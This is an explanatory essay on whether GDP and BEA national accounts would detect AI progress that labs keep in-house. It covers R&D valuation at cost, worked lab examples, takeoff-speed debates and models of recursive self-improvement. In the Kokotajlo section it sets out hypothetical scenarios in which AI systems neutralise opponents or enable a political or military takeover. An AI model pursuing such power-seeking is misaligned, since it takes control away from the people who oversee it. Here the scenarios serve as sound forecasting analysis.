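# Would economic statistics detect AI progress that labs use in-house?

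## What do economic statistics count, and what is in-house use of AI?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Statistical agencies estimate GDP, and related figures for investment, trade and productivity, largely from records of firms' sales, purchases and wages. An AI lab (a company that develops frontier AI models) appears in those records as a seller when customers pay to use its models. A lab uses its models in-house when it runs them on its own research and engineering instead of selling their output. Whether rapid AI progress through in-house use would appear in official statistics depends on what statisticians count and how they value it.

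### Two labs with the same model

Suppose two labs own identical models, and each spends $4 billion a year on wages and $6 billion on rented computing and electricity. Lab A sells access to its model and takes in $12 billion a year. Lab B sells nothing and runs its model on its own research, while investors cover its costs.

Statisticians can see Lab A's invoices, its price for each unit of use, and its customers at home and abroad. Like Lab A, Lab B has a payroll and suppliers, but it has no sales, price or customers. Its research still counts as production, but because nobody bought it, statisticians have to estimate its value, generally from what it cost to produce.

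| $ billion a year | Lab A (sells access) | Lab B (own research) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 12 | 0 |
| Research for own use, at cost | 0 | 10 |
| Purchased computing and electricity | 6 | 6 |
| Value added (output minus purchases) | 6 | 4 |

The $2 billion gap in value added is Lab A's profit. A larger difference appears when the models improve. Suppose the same computing now yields twice as much useful work. Lab A can sell more, charge more, or cut its price per task, and any of these changes will show up in its accounts. Lab B's research still costs $10 billion, so its entry in the statistics stays the same, however much faster the research goes.

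According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the user at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in that organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time. OpenAI calculated the dollar figures from the prices it charges outside developers. Its researchers did not pay those prices, so the figures do not represent actual sales.

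### GDP as production, spending and income

In *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, describes three equivalent ways to calculate it. The production method adds up value added, which is what each industry produces minus what it buys from other industries and uses up. The spending method adds up what households, investing businesses, governments and foreigners pay as final users. The income method adds up wages, profits, the wear on capital, and taxes on production, and its total is called gross domestic income (GDI).

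*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives an example in which production, spending and income all total $100. A telecommunications company pays a software firm $100 for a customer-service program with AI in it. The software firm buys $20 of rent, electricity and repairs to make it. By production, the software firm adds $80 and its suppliers add $20. By spending, the telecommunications company has invested $100. By income, workers at the software firm and its suppliers receive $60, and the remaining $40 is operating surplus, which is roughly profit before depreciation.

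Textbooks write the spending route as GDP = C + I + G + X − M, where C is consumption, I is investment, G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. BEA (2025) explains that imports are subtracted at the end because the data on retail sales and inventories do not separate foreign goods from domestic ones. An imported AI chip is therefore added as investment and subtracted as an import, so its purchase leaves GDP unchanged.

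GDP and GDI measure only current production. A rise in the price of an existing asset is not production, so BEA leaves capital gains out of income. If investors doubled their valuation of Lab B, GDP would not change.

### The accounting terms

A final good is sold to its last user, while an intermediate input is used to make another product. When a car plant buys tyres, the price of the car already includes their value, so adding both would count the tyres twice. The same rule applies to AI services. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The AI provider adds $25 and the software firm $75, so GDP is $100, not $125. If Lab A's customers are businesses, its $12 billion is included in the value of what those businesses sell.

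Investment is spending on fixed assets, which BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) defines as produced assets used in production for more than a year. These include buildings, machines and some assets without physical form, which economists call intangible capital. In 1999 BEA began to treat software as investment, but it did not do the same for research and development (R&D) until 2013. Under the pre-2013 rules, Lab B's research would have counted as a cost with no corresponding output.

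Own-account production is what a business makes for its own use, such as in-house software or research. Highfill and colleagues also consider a case where the telecommunications company builds its AI program itself. They record $50 of investment in R&D and $50 in software, and GDP is again $100, although nobody bought anything.

Nominal output is output valued at the prices of the time, and real output is nominal output adjusted for price changes. Statisticians make the adjustment by dividing nominal output by a price index, called a deflator. If spending on software rises from $100 to $110 while the index rises by 4%, real output rises by 5.8%, to about $105.80 (110 ÷ 1.04).

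Quality adjustment corrects the price index when a product gets better, and BEA counts the improvement as extra quantity. If an AI subscription stays at $20 a month while the model comes to do twice the work, an unadjusted index stays flat, but a fully adjusted index falls by half and real output per subscription doubles. Lab B charges no price for its own use of the model, so there is nothing to adjust.

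Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain. Suppose labour grows by 1% and earns 60% of income, while capital grows by 3% and earns 40%. Inputs account for 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 percentage points of growth. If output grows by 3%, TFP grows by the remaining 1.2%. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it also includes any error in measured output or input growth.

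### What a lab does with its computers

AI developers distinguish training, which makes or improves a model, from inference, which runs the model to produce output. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs report how they divide their computing among evaluation, experiments, inference for their own staff, service to customers, and several stages of training. Four uses of computing matter for economic statistics.

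A final training run produces the model that the lab releases. Before that, the lab runs experiments, which include trials at various scales, tests of new ideas, and training models that it never releases. These experiments and the generation of training data together cost more than the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D computing in 2024. The other two uses of computing are inference for customers, as at Lab A, and inference for the lab's own researchers, as at Lab B.

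In-house use covers inference for the lab's own research and engineering. It includes agents that write code, monitor training runs or analyse results, and models that generate training data or test other models. At OpenAI, code for research and infrastructure was the main category of what agents wrote in January 2026. By August, technical help and run monitoring had also grown notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share.

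The definition of in-house use excludes inference for customers. It also excludes final training runs and experiments, since human researchers can plan and launch both without AI. When an agent designs an experiment, the agent's work is in-house use, but the computing used to run the experiment is experimental compute. The distinction matters because a lab's computing bill can rise steeply from larger experiments alone, with no change in who does the research.

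A lab's use of its own AI outside research is a borderline case. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's legal, finance and recruiting departments made Codex, its coding agent, their main AI tool around April 2026. A lawyer who drafts a contract with Codex is using the lab's own model but is not doing AI research, so this does not count as in-house use. But the lawyer's use and the researcher's may well run on the same machines and appear in the same bill in the company's accounts.

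In-house use differs from both internal deployment and AI research automation. Internal deployment usually refers to who has access to a system. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites one definition that covers systems that only company employees, and perhaps a few outside experts, can access. But a lab can heavily use a model in-house that it also sells to the public, or withhold a model that it hardly uses. Chan and colleagues use "AI research automation" to mean using AI to carry out parts of AI research and development, whoever owns the model. A university group that buys access to a model from Lab A and uses it to carry out AI research is automating research without any in-house use, and its payments show up as ordinary sales.

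Lab B is an extreme case, but many of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expect labs to move in its direction. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of AI research, half expected labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. One participant described a middle course, in which a lab keeps its large base model internal and sells cheaper models trained on the large model's output. Statisticians would then see a market price only for the weaker models. These are predictions from a small sample, so they give a reason to take Lab B seriously but little more.

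### Four ways a statistic can fail

Statisticians can leave an activity out, value it wrongly, count it together with other activities, or publish the figure too late to be useful. These problems need different remedies. A better price index does not help measure an activity that nobody records, and a new survey helps little if its results arrive three years later.

Statistics fail most plainly when they omit an activity. The international rulebook for GDP is the System of National Accounts. A draft chapter of its 2025 edition, the United Nations' *Production account*, leaves out the cooking, cleaning and childcare that households do for themselves, partly because this work has limited effects on the rest of the economy and typically has no suitable market prices. The same chapter counts knowledge-capturing products, including computer programs, that a firm makes for itself. Lab B's research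 is therefore in GDP in principle, even though both reasons for leaving out housework might seem to apply to it. *Output (P.1)*, a text of older European accounting rules, excludes what a local unit makes and uses up within the same period from both its output and its inputs. Under that rule, the inference used in Lab B's research would not be recorded separately, even if it amounted to a billion hours of agent work.

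Wrong valuation is harder to spot because a figure exists and looks normal. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that AI can produce software and other lasting works at almost no extra cost to the user, which makes cost a poor guide to what the works are worth. They see a related problem with deflators. When an AI service improves but its price does not change, statisticians may undercount real output. The cost problem applies directly to Lab B, while the deflator problem applies first to Lab A, whose prices statisticians can at least observe.

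A statistic can have the right total and still hide an activity by combining it with others. Highfill and colleagues note that BEA's detailed product tables distinguish three types of blade for powered woodworking saws but have a single category for engineering services and none solely for AI. The National Science Foundation, whose surveys supply most of BEA's data on R&D spending, has identified AI-related R&D separately since 2019. That category is narrower, but it still combines spending on a lab's agents with spending on its human researchers, and Lab B's spending with that of every other company that works on AI. The gains from using AI are no easier to isolate. In the code-generator example, they should raise the software firm's operating surplus, which also reflects everything else that affects its profit.

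Economic statistics are delayed partly by their publication schedules. BEA releases its first estimate of GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends, using only the spending route. Income figures typically follow with the second estimate, and figures by industry with the third. Surveys of AI use can be much slower. Britain's Management and Expectations Survey, which began to ask firms about AI in its most recent round, runs every three years, according to Coyle and Poquiz. They also expect statistics to show a transformed economy only after long lags, because agencies first have to update their classifications, data collection and even concepts. BEA made one such change of concept in 2013, when it decided to treat R&D as investment. In-house use can change within months. In OpenAI's research department, median use of the company's AI tools in June 2026 was 56 times its level the previous November.

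## Could AI capabilities accelerate inside labs while GDP barely moves?

For years before labs used AI agents in their own research, forecasters disagreed about whether economic growth would speed up before the most powerful AI systems arrived or only afterwards. Many of their arguments also apply to AI that labs use in-house.

### Christiano's test

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, from minutes or days (fast) to decades or centuries (slow). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

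A slow takeoff in this sense would still be very fast. World GDP now doubles about every 25 years, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of 2.8% a year, while doubling in four years requires about 19%. Christiano expects a phase like that because inventions usually have slightly worse predecessors. If someone can build a transformative AI system this year, someone could probably have built a weaker one last year, and it would already have been worth a lot.

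Another post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, objects that AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, so it can improve steadily for years without a major effect on GDP until just before it becomes transformative. Christiano replied with a calculation that assumes AI can replace human workers perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which also doubles world output if human output grows a little as usual. Tripling is therefore roughly the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. The table applies his formula to tripling and to tenfold growth, with human output held constant.

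| Year | AI output at year's end, if it triples yearly (% of human output) | World growth | AI output at year's end, if it grows tenfold yearly (% of human output) | World growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 11 | 7% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 33 | 20% | 1.3 | 1% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% | 12.5 | 11% |
| 5 | 300 | 100% | 125 | 100% |

GDP gives about three years of clear warning if AI capability triples, but only one year if it grows tenfold. In the tenfold case, capability has already been growing at that rate for several years by the time the warning appears.

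When Christiano wrote, he thought AI output was more than tripling each year. He expected this growth to slow, partly because people and AI are more productive together than apart, and partly because research needs computers and large training runs as well as labour. Even so, he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow.

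Christiano also said takeoff could be faster because AI workers may concentrate in AI research far more than human workers do. If half of AI's work went back into improving AI, progress could speed up once AI was doing the work of millions of people rather than billions. His formula counts all AI output, whether or not anyone buys it, but official GDP would count Lab B's research at cost. If most AI output stayed in-house, measured growth could therefore be lower than the table shows.

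### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, rejects economic growth as a yardstick. He thinks forecasters should care about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could come before any visible disaster, for example on the day a lab deploys a dangerous system or finishes training it.

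Kokotajlo then observes that AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, each after its own delay. The two would arrive together only if roughly the same capabilities caused both and the delays were similar. He sees no particular reason to expect that, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who does.

The point of no return could come before AI speeds up the whole economy. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run could guide a political faction, but employers will not replace ordinary workers with AI until the AI is cheaper. Speeding up the whole economy also takes time, because companies have to design and test new products, build factories and displace established competitors. Kokotajlo thinks a political or military takeover could be quicker, and notes that Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. Regulation could add to the economic delay if it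 kept AI out of most industries until the technology was powerful enough to get around the rules.

Two of his scenarios come close to in-house use. In one, superpowers in a kind of cold war keep most of the world's best AI research off the market, so growth does not accelerate, though it could have. In the other, which he calls a "sonic boom", research tools improve so quickly that labs build several better generations of them before the first has raised world growth above 3% a year.

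Kokotajlo also cites European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output did not really pick up until about 1850. This is the weakest part of his case, because a world total can hide much faster growth in the few conquering countries, and estimates of output in 1700 are rough. Christiano also objected to the precedent, and Kokotajlo has written that he takes the objection seriously.

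He allows that growth could accelerate at the same time as the point of no return, or years earlier, but argues that the link between them is too loose to rely on. He illustrates this with a scenario for each direction. In one, companies take several years to deploy each new technology, and world growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year with no period at 30% in between. In the other, a human-level system costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy, so world output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

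The economist Matthew Barnett replied with historical evidence that strengthens the case. Firms have to reorganise around a technology such as electricity or the computer, and output can even fall while they do. Christiano was not persuaded. He expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a system and gain from it in the months or years before a much better one exists. Both accept that growth follows capability, and they disagree mainly about how long the delay is.

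*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that the delay could last indefinitely. If governments keep AI from changing housing or medicine, people could have very strong AI tools without becoming much richer. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson also cautioned that although GDP growth is easy to measure, AI capabilities could grow explosively with little or very delayed effect on it.

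Davidson instead measured takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and estimated how long AI would take to go from 20% to 100%. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion if businesses used it wherever it was profitable. In his best-guess scenario, takeoff took about 5 years, or about 12 if he left out AI's effects on its own development and on the economy. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the median was 3 years. If Davidson's median is right and companies take several years to adopt each system, most of the takeoff could be over before its start shows up in GDP.

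### Narrow and broad capabilities

Kokotajlo's argument leaves open how research could accelerate without the same models transforming other work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a mechanism. Their model separates a narrow capability, which helps improve AI algorithms, from a broad capability, which raises economic output. It uses these symbols:

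- A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half as much computing to train a model of the same capability.
- Ȧ is the amount by which A improves in a given period.
- C₁ is narrow capability and C₂ is broad capability.
- Y is economic output.

Better algorithms (A) raise C₁, and higher C₁ produces better algorithms, forming a loop inside the lab (A → C₁ → Ȧ → A). Better algorithms also raise C₂, which raises output (A → C₂ → Y). In this version of the model, neither C₂ nor Y affects A, so the loop inside the lab does not depend on the economy.

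Economists describe the strength of each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. The elasticity of Ȧ to A is written ε(Ȧ,A). Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of A keeps rising without any increase in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. The growth rate is Ȧ divided by A, so it rises only if a 1% increase in A increases Ȧ by more than 1%. In symbols:

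ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) > 1

The first term measures the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. Past discoveries can make further progress easier by supplying tools, or harder by using up the simple ideas. Researchers have found this term to be well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more research effort. The product after the plus sign represents the loop through narrow capability.

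In an invented example, the first term is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises narrow capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in narrow capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.4%. The sum is 0.4 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2, so the research accelerates. If efficiency starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, it rises tenfold in a little under two years, and by then it is growing at 158% a year. Without help from AI, the sum would be 0.4, and the growth rate would fall to about 25% after the same tenfold gain.

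Output is another matter. Whether broad capability accelerates depends also on how much of each gain in efficiency passes through to it, and on whether that share is changing. The model adds a term for this change, called a superelasticity:

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) + superelasticity > 1

Suppose the superelasticity is −0.5, so that the pass-through shrinks by about 0.5% for each 1% gain in efficiency. The sum is then 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is below 1, so broad capability grows more slowly over time. If AI added 1 percentage point to GDP growth at the start, it adds half a point once efficiency has risen tenfold, even though research inside the lab is moving faster than it was at the start.

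AI's effect on GDP growth can be hard to see even if the pass-through does not shrink. If AI initially adds 0.1 percentage points to growth and the superelasticity is zero, it adds 0.16 points after the tenfold gain. That increase is much smaller than the year-to-year variation in GDP growth from other causes.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of training data outside AI research could shrink the pass-through. They also expect AI to advance fastest where it can easily check its answers, as when optimising an algorithm. They admit that the clean division into C₁ and C₂ is a strong simplification. Checkable work also includes much of mathematics and programming, so even a narrow acceleration would have some effect on the economy. A method found in narrow research could also improve models generally. Their rough calibration suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to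 sustain itself.

A narrow acceleration could also stop early, because AI may be able to improve only some of the kinds of algorithm used in training. Suppose a lab needs two processes that each use half of its computing. If AI cuts the computing needed for one to almost nothing and doesn't improve the other, the lab's total computing needs fall by half at most. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. A spurt could be rapid but end before any customer noticed it.

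The strongest objection comes from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that a researcher's job takes more than reasoning. It also requires acting independently, handling text, images and other media, and keeping track of long projects. By the time AI can do all of that, they write, it can also do most other jobs, and automating those would probably create far more value than automating research alone.

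This is a good reason to doubt that labs could fully automate research for long without affecting the rest of the economy. The argument is weaker for partial automation. Agents that write code and run experiments may greatly speed up a lab's research while people still choose the projects, and those agents need not be able to do most other jobs. Even if AI could do most jobs, employers would need time to reorganise around it.

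### Loops through money

The narrow model holds computing constant, but labs want more of it every year and have to pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add economic feedback loops to a version of the model with a single capability, C. Higher capability raises output, Y, which funds more data and computing, and these raise capability again. They note that Y can stand for GDP, one company's revenue, or the whole budget a lab can raise from customers and investors. If Y is a lab's budget, the feedback can be fully active while GDP hardly changes.

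The extra feedback loops could be enough to make capabilities accelerate. In another invented case, the direct effect of past discoveries is again 0.4. A 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 1.5%, and 1% more capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.3% and the lab's budget by 0.1%. Increasing training compute and data together by 1% raises capability by 1.5%, and 1% more research compute raises the flow of improvements by 0.6%.

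| Loop | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research inside the lab | (0.3 × 1.5) ÷ (1 − 0.4) | 0.75 |
| Budget → training compute and data | 0.1 × 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Budget → research compute | (1.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 1.05 |

The total for research alone is below 1, and adding the budget raises it to just above 1. Research alone is also below 1 under the original condition, since 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85.

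*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole economy. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors together lead to explosive growth within six years. In their review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone. The effect on GDP therefore depends a lot on how soon AI is used outside the labs.

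### How long could labs keep it up?

Labs are under pressure to turn their research into products because they need money, in-house use takes computing power away from paying customers, and rivals may sell a comparable product first.

A lab without sales depends on investors. If Lab B kept its wages at $4 billion a year but tripled its $6 billion computing bill every year, close to the growth rate Cunningham and colleagues report for the world's stock of AI chips, its annual costs would be $10 billion, $22 billion, $58 billion and $166 billion, or $256 billion over four years. The fifth year alone would cost $490 billion. Investors might cover the first four years if the research results were impressive, but they would be unlikely to cover the fifth unless they expected revenue soon. Even $490 billion is only about 0.5% of a $100 trillion world economy, so the lab could run out of money before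 its spending visibly changed world growth. If all its progress came from better algorithms and its computing bill stayed flat, $256 billion would last for 25 years.

Cunningham and colleagues observe that AI labs' budgets come largely from investors who expect future returns, and less from current revenue. But investors want evidence that they will be repaid, and sales are the most convincing kind. If a lab's computing bill is growing quickly, investors' patience seems likely to last four or five years at most.

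When a lab uses chips for its own research, it pays for the chips and also gives up the income it could have earned by selling their output, which economists call an opportunity cost. If a lab runs 100,000 chips on research all year, and customers would have paid $6 for the output of each chip-hour, it gives up about $5.3 billion in sales. When its models improve, customers may be willing to pay $12, and the same research then costs the lab about $10.5 billion in lost sales. On this view, keeping models in the lab becomes harder to justify as they improve.

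The objection is valid but incomplete, because better models can also make research more productive. A profit-seeking lab will keep chips on research as long as it expects an extra hour of their use there to be worth more than selling that hour to customers. During an acceleration, the value of that research hour could rise as fast as the price customers would pay. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests in-house use is highly valuable and becoming more so, though it does not show whether the computing was taken from customers or from other research.

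Opportunity cost therefore sets no fixed limit on how long a lab holds back chips from customers. The lab has reason to return them to serving customers when research slows, for instance because a growth spurt has ended. In the first worked example, efficiency rose tenfold in just under two years. If progress had then stalled, the lab would have had a motive to hold back its chips for about that long.

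Competition is probably the strongest pressure on labs to release their models. If one lab keeps a model to itself and another sells something equally good six months later, the first loses customers as well as its lead. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that where a lead in capability could be decisive, companies have strong reasons to reserve their most capable systems for work too valuable or too risky to expose to outsiders, including AI research. The paper quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". It also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had set an internal goal of an automated AI research intern by September 2026.

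Both incentives can operate at once. A lab has to match what its rivals sell to keep its customers, but that may be well short of its best model, so it could sell only weaker models. The gap between the best model in the lab and the best on the market should then last about as long as the lab's lead, probably months. It could last much longer if every leading lab held back by a similar margin, or if governments ordered them to, as in Kokotajlo's cold war scenario.

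GDP still lags after a lab releases a model, because customers need time to put it to use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years, or less than 0.3% a year. They were considering the AI their firms had or foresaw, and much better systems might spread faster. Still, some months of in-house use before release plus a year or two of adoption make a gap of two or three years quite plausible. A ten-year gap would need much more unusual conditions, such as flat computing costs combined with rivals that also held back their models.

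### A late response or a wrong measurement?

If GDP stays flat while a lab's models improve rapidly, the improvement may not have affected GDP yet, or GDP may mismeasure an effect that has already happened. Suppose Lab B spends $10 billion on research in year 1 and discovers a much better way to train models. In year 3, it releases a product that its customers use to produce an extra $100 billion of goods and services. GDP in year 1 correctly excludes the $100 billion because nobody has produced it yet, so better statistics would not make it appear sooner.

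However, the research is part of year 1's output. If another lab would have paid $60 billion for the discovery, recording it at $10 billion understates that year's investment by $50 billion. Waiting until year 3 does not correct this figure, so statisticians would have to value the research differently.

Kokotajlo's argument is almost entirely about delay. The narrow acceleration in the model of Cunningham and colleagues is also a case of delay, because output fails to speed up until the capabilities that would raise it have improved enough. Christiano's argument is closer to one about mismeasurement. He thinks takeoff will probably look fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending on how they value AI research relative to other intellectual work. He imagines alien accountants who value everything on Earth by the future benefits it will bring. They would record the lab's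 progress before any customer did, and he considers a fast takeoff fairly unlikely by their figures.

Unlike those accountants, statisticians cannot know in year 1 what the research will lead to. The $60 billion price depends on the discovery eventually improving products that people want. If the discovery only helps the lab score higher on narrow tasks, a buyer would have overpaid, and $10 billion may not be an understatement. The price could also rise later only because investors became more optimistic, which would be a capital gain and not production. With no sale in year 1, statisticians would have little evidence to tell these cases apart.

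## How do the national accounts record a lab's own use of its AI?

BEA counts research that a lab keeps to itself as investment and values it at cost, as with Lab B. The amount therefore depends on which costs BEA includes and where it gets the data, not on how much work the AI did.

### Research and software as investment

BEA took about twenty years to start counting R&D as investment. *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (Moylan and Okubo, 2020) reports that BEA took up the question in 1992 and published an experimental satellite account, a set of supplementary figures outside GDP, in 1994. BEA made the change in 2013, after the 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts recommended it. Until then, BEA had treated R&D as business accountants still do, deducting it from sales as a current cost because the benefits of any one project are uncertain.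 A lab with no sales therefore reports its whole research budget as a loss, even though BEA counts it as investment.

Failed research also counts as investment. In the 1994 account, BEA included unsuccessful projects on the assumption that the returns from successful ones pay for them, much as it counts dry wells in oil exploration. A failed experiment adds as much to investment as a breakthrough that cost the same.

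A lab's in-house work can count as either R&D or own-account software. BEA moved software originals, the master versions from which a company makes copies for sale, out of own-account software and into R&D (Chute, McCulla and Smith, 2018, *Preview of the 2018 Comprehensive Update of the National Income and Product Accounts*). It treats software built into other products the same way. A model that a lab means to sell would most naturally count as R&D, and a program that schedules jobs on the lab's own chips as own-account software. Investment in own-account software was $97.4 billion in 2024, according to *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, while private investment in R&D was running at about $800 billion a year.

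### BEA's three examples

Highfill and colleagues trace their three examples through BEA's supply and use tables, which show what each industry makes and who buys it. The table compares the program that a telecommunications company buys for $100, the one the company builds in-house, and the one that a software firm writes with a $25 AI code generator and then sells.

| $ | Program sold | Program built in-house | Program written with a $25 AI tool |
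|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in software | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Investment in R&D | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Intermediate inputs | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Wages | 60 | not shown | 75 |
| Operating surplus | 40 | 100 | 25 |
| Total output of all firms | 120 | 100 | 125 |
| GDP | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Total output varies because it includes what firms buy from one another, but GDP is $100 in every case.

The whole $100 in the in-house column appears as operating surplus because Highfill and colleagues assume that the company uses staff and equipment it already has. The company was already deducting those employees' wages from its income, so when BEA recognises the new assets, it adds their value to the company's surplus, although nobody receives this surplus in cash.

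In the third case, the AI provider pays $20 of its $25 in wages and keeps $5. Highfill and colleagues treat the fee as an intermediate input because it covers three months' use. BEA would generally count software that lasts a year or more as investment.

None of the examples has a firm using its own AI model to make something else. Suppose the software firm in the third case already owned the code generator and ran it with its own staff and machines. The $25 purchase, which was the only entry related to AI, would disappear. The firm's value added would rise from $75 to $100, and GDP would still be $100. When a lab uses its model for its own research, there is no sale of the final product either.

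### How BEA works out the cost

*Concepts, Data, and Methods* (Guci, Medeiros and van Duym 2025), a guide to BEA's experimental figures on R&D production, explains that BEA measures R&D that a company performs for someone else by the receipts from that work, and R&D that it performs for itself by the sum of the work's costs. A discovery like Lab B's would therefore enter the accounts at $60 billion instead of about $10 billion if another company had commissioned it at that price.

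The sum includes a limited allowance for profit. Before 2018, BEA counted wages, purchased inputs and the depreciation of the machines and buildings used in the work. *Improved Estimates of the National Income and Product Accounts* (2018) announced that BEA had replaced depreciation with capital services. As Chute and colleagues explain, capital services are depreciation plus a return on the assets, and BEA applied the change to its estimates of private companies' own-account R&D and software from 2007 onwards. BEA wanted to reflect the opportunity cost of the money companies tie up in equipment.

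BEA uses an external rate of return, taken from the Bureau of Labor Statistics rather than from the business's own profits. If a lab owns $20 billion of chips and the rate is 5%, the allowance is $1 billion whether or not the research succeeds. A lab that rents all its equipment gets almost no allowance. BEA does not add a mark-up for what the lab expects to earn from its discoveries.

A trained model is also capital, because earlier research produced it and the lab uses it to do more research. In principle, BEA could add a return on the model as well as on the chips. But its handbook mentions only structures and equipment when describing how BEA adjusts depreciation for R&D, so BEA probably adds nothing for the model. Even if BEA included the model, it would presumably start from the model's development cost, which may be far less than the model is worth.

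BEA estimates own-account software from wages instead of asking companies what they spent, so AI could push the figure in the wrong direction. BEA multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts in an industry by their wages, halves the result on the assumption that they spend about half their time on new or improved in-house software, and adds other costs in proportion. Suppose 200 programmers earn $300,000 each. Of their $60 million in wages, BEA counts $30 million before other costs. If AI agents allow 100 programmers to write the same software, BEA counts $15 million, even if the company has spent all the savings on computing. BEA derives the ratios for other costs mainly from the Economic Census, which takes place every five years, so its estimates could be slow to reflect a shift from wages to computing.

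BEA values films, books, music and long-lived television programmes by the net income it expects them to earn, discounted at 7% a year, rather than by cost, because it lacks good information on what most of them cost to make. If it valued a lab's model this way and expected the model to earn $5 billion a year for three years, it would record about $13.1 billion (5 ÷ 1.07 + 5 ÷ 1.07² + 5 ÷ 1.07³), whatever the research had cost. In practice, though, BEA multiplies an industry's current revenue by standard ratios. That method gives zero for a lab with no revenue, which is worse than using cost.

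### A lab that spends $10 billion

Suppose a lab sells nothing and spends $10 billion a year on research, with $3 billion going to staff and $7 billion to computing. If it rents its chips from a US cloud company, the $7 billion is an intermediate input. BEA records $10 billion of R&D investment. The lab contributes $3 billion of value added, and the cloud company and its suppliers contribute $7 billion if they are all in the United States.

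Now suppose the lab owns its chips and its books show the same $7 billion of computing costs. It spends $1 billion on electricity and maintenance, and the other $6 billion is depreciation. BEA adds a 5% return on chips worth $20 billion, which is $1 billion, so it values the research at $11 billion.

| $ billion a year | Rented chips | Owned chips |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 3 | 3 |
| Purchases from other firms | 7 | 1 |
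| Depreciation of chips | 0 | 6 |
| Return on chips | 0 | 1 |
| Research recorded as investment | 10 | 11 |
| Value added at the lab | 3 | 10 |
| Value added at suppliers | 7 | 1 |
| Contribution to GDP | 10 | 11 |

BEA makes these calculations for whole industries, not individual labs, so the table shows only the principle. The extra $1 billion in the second column does not represent more research. A cloud company includes its profit in the rent, but a lab records no charge in its books for the money tied up in its chips. BEA's allowance makes up for this.

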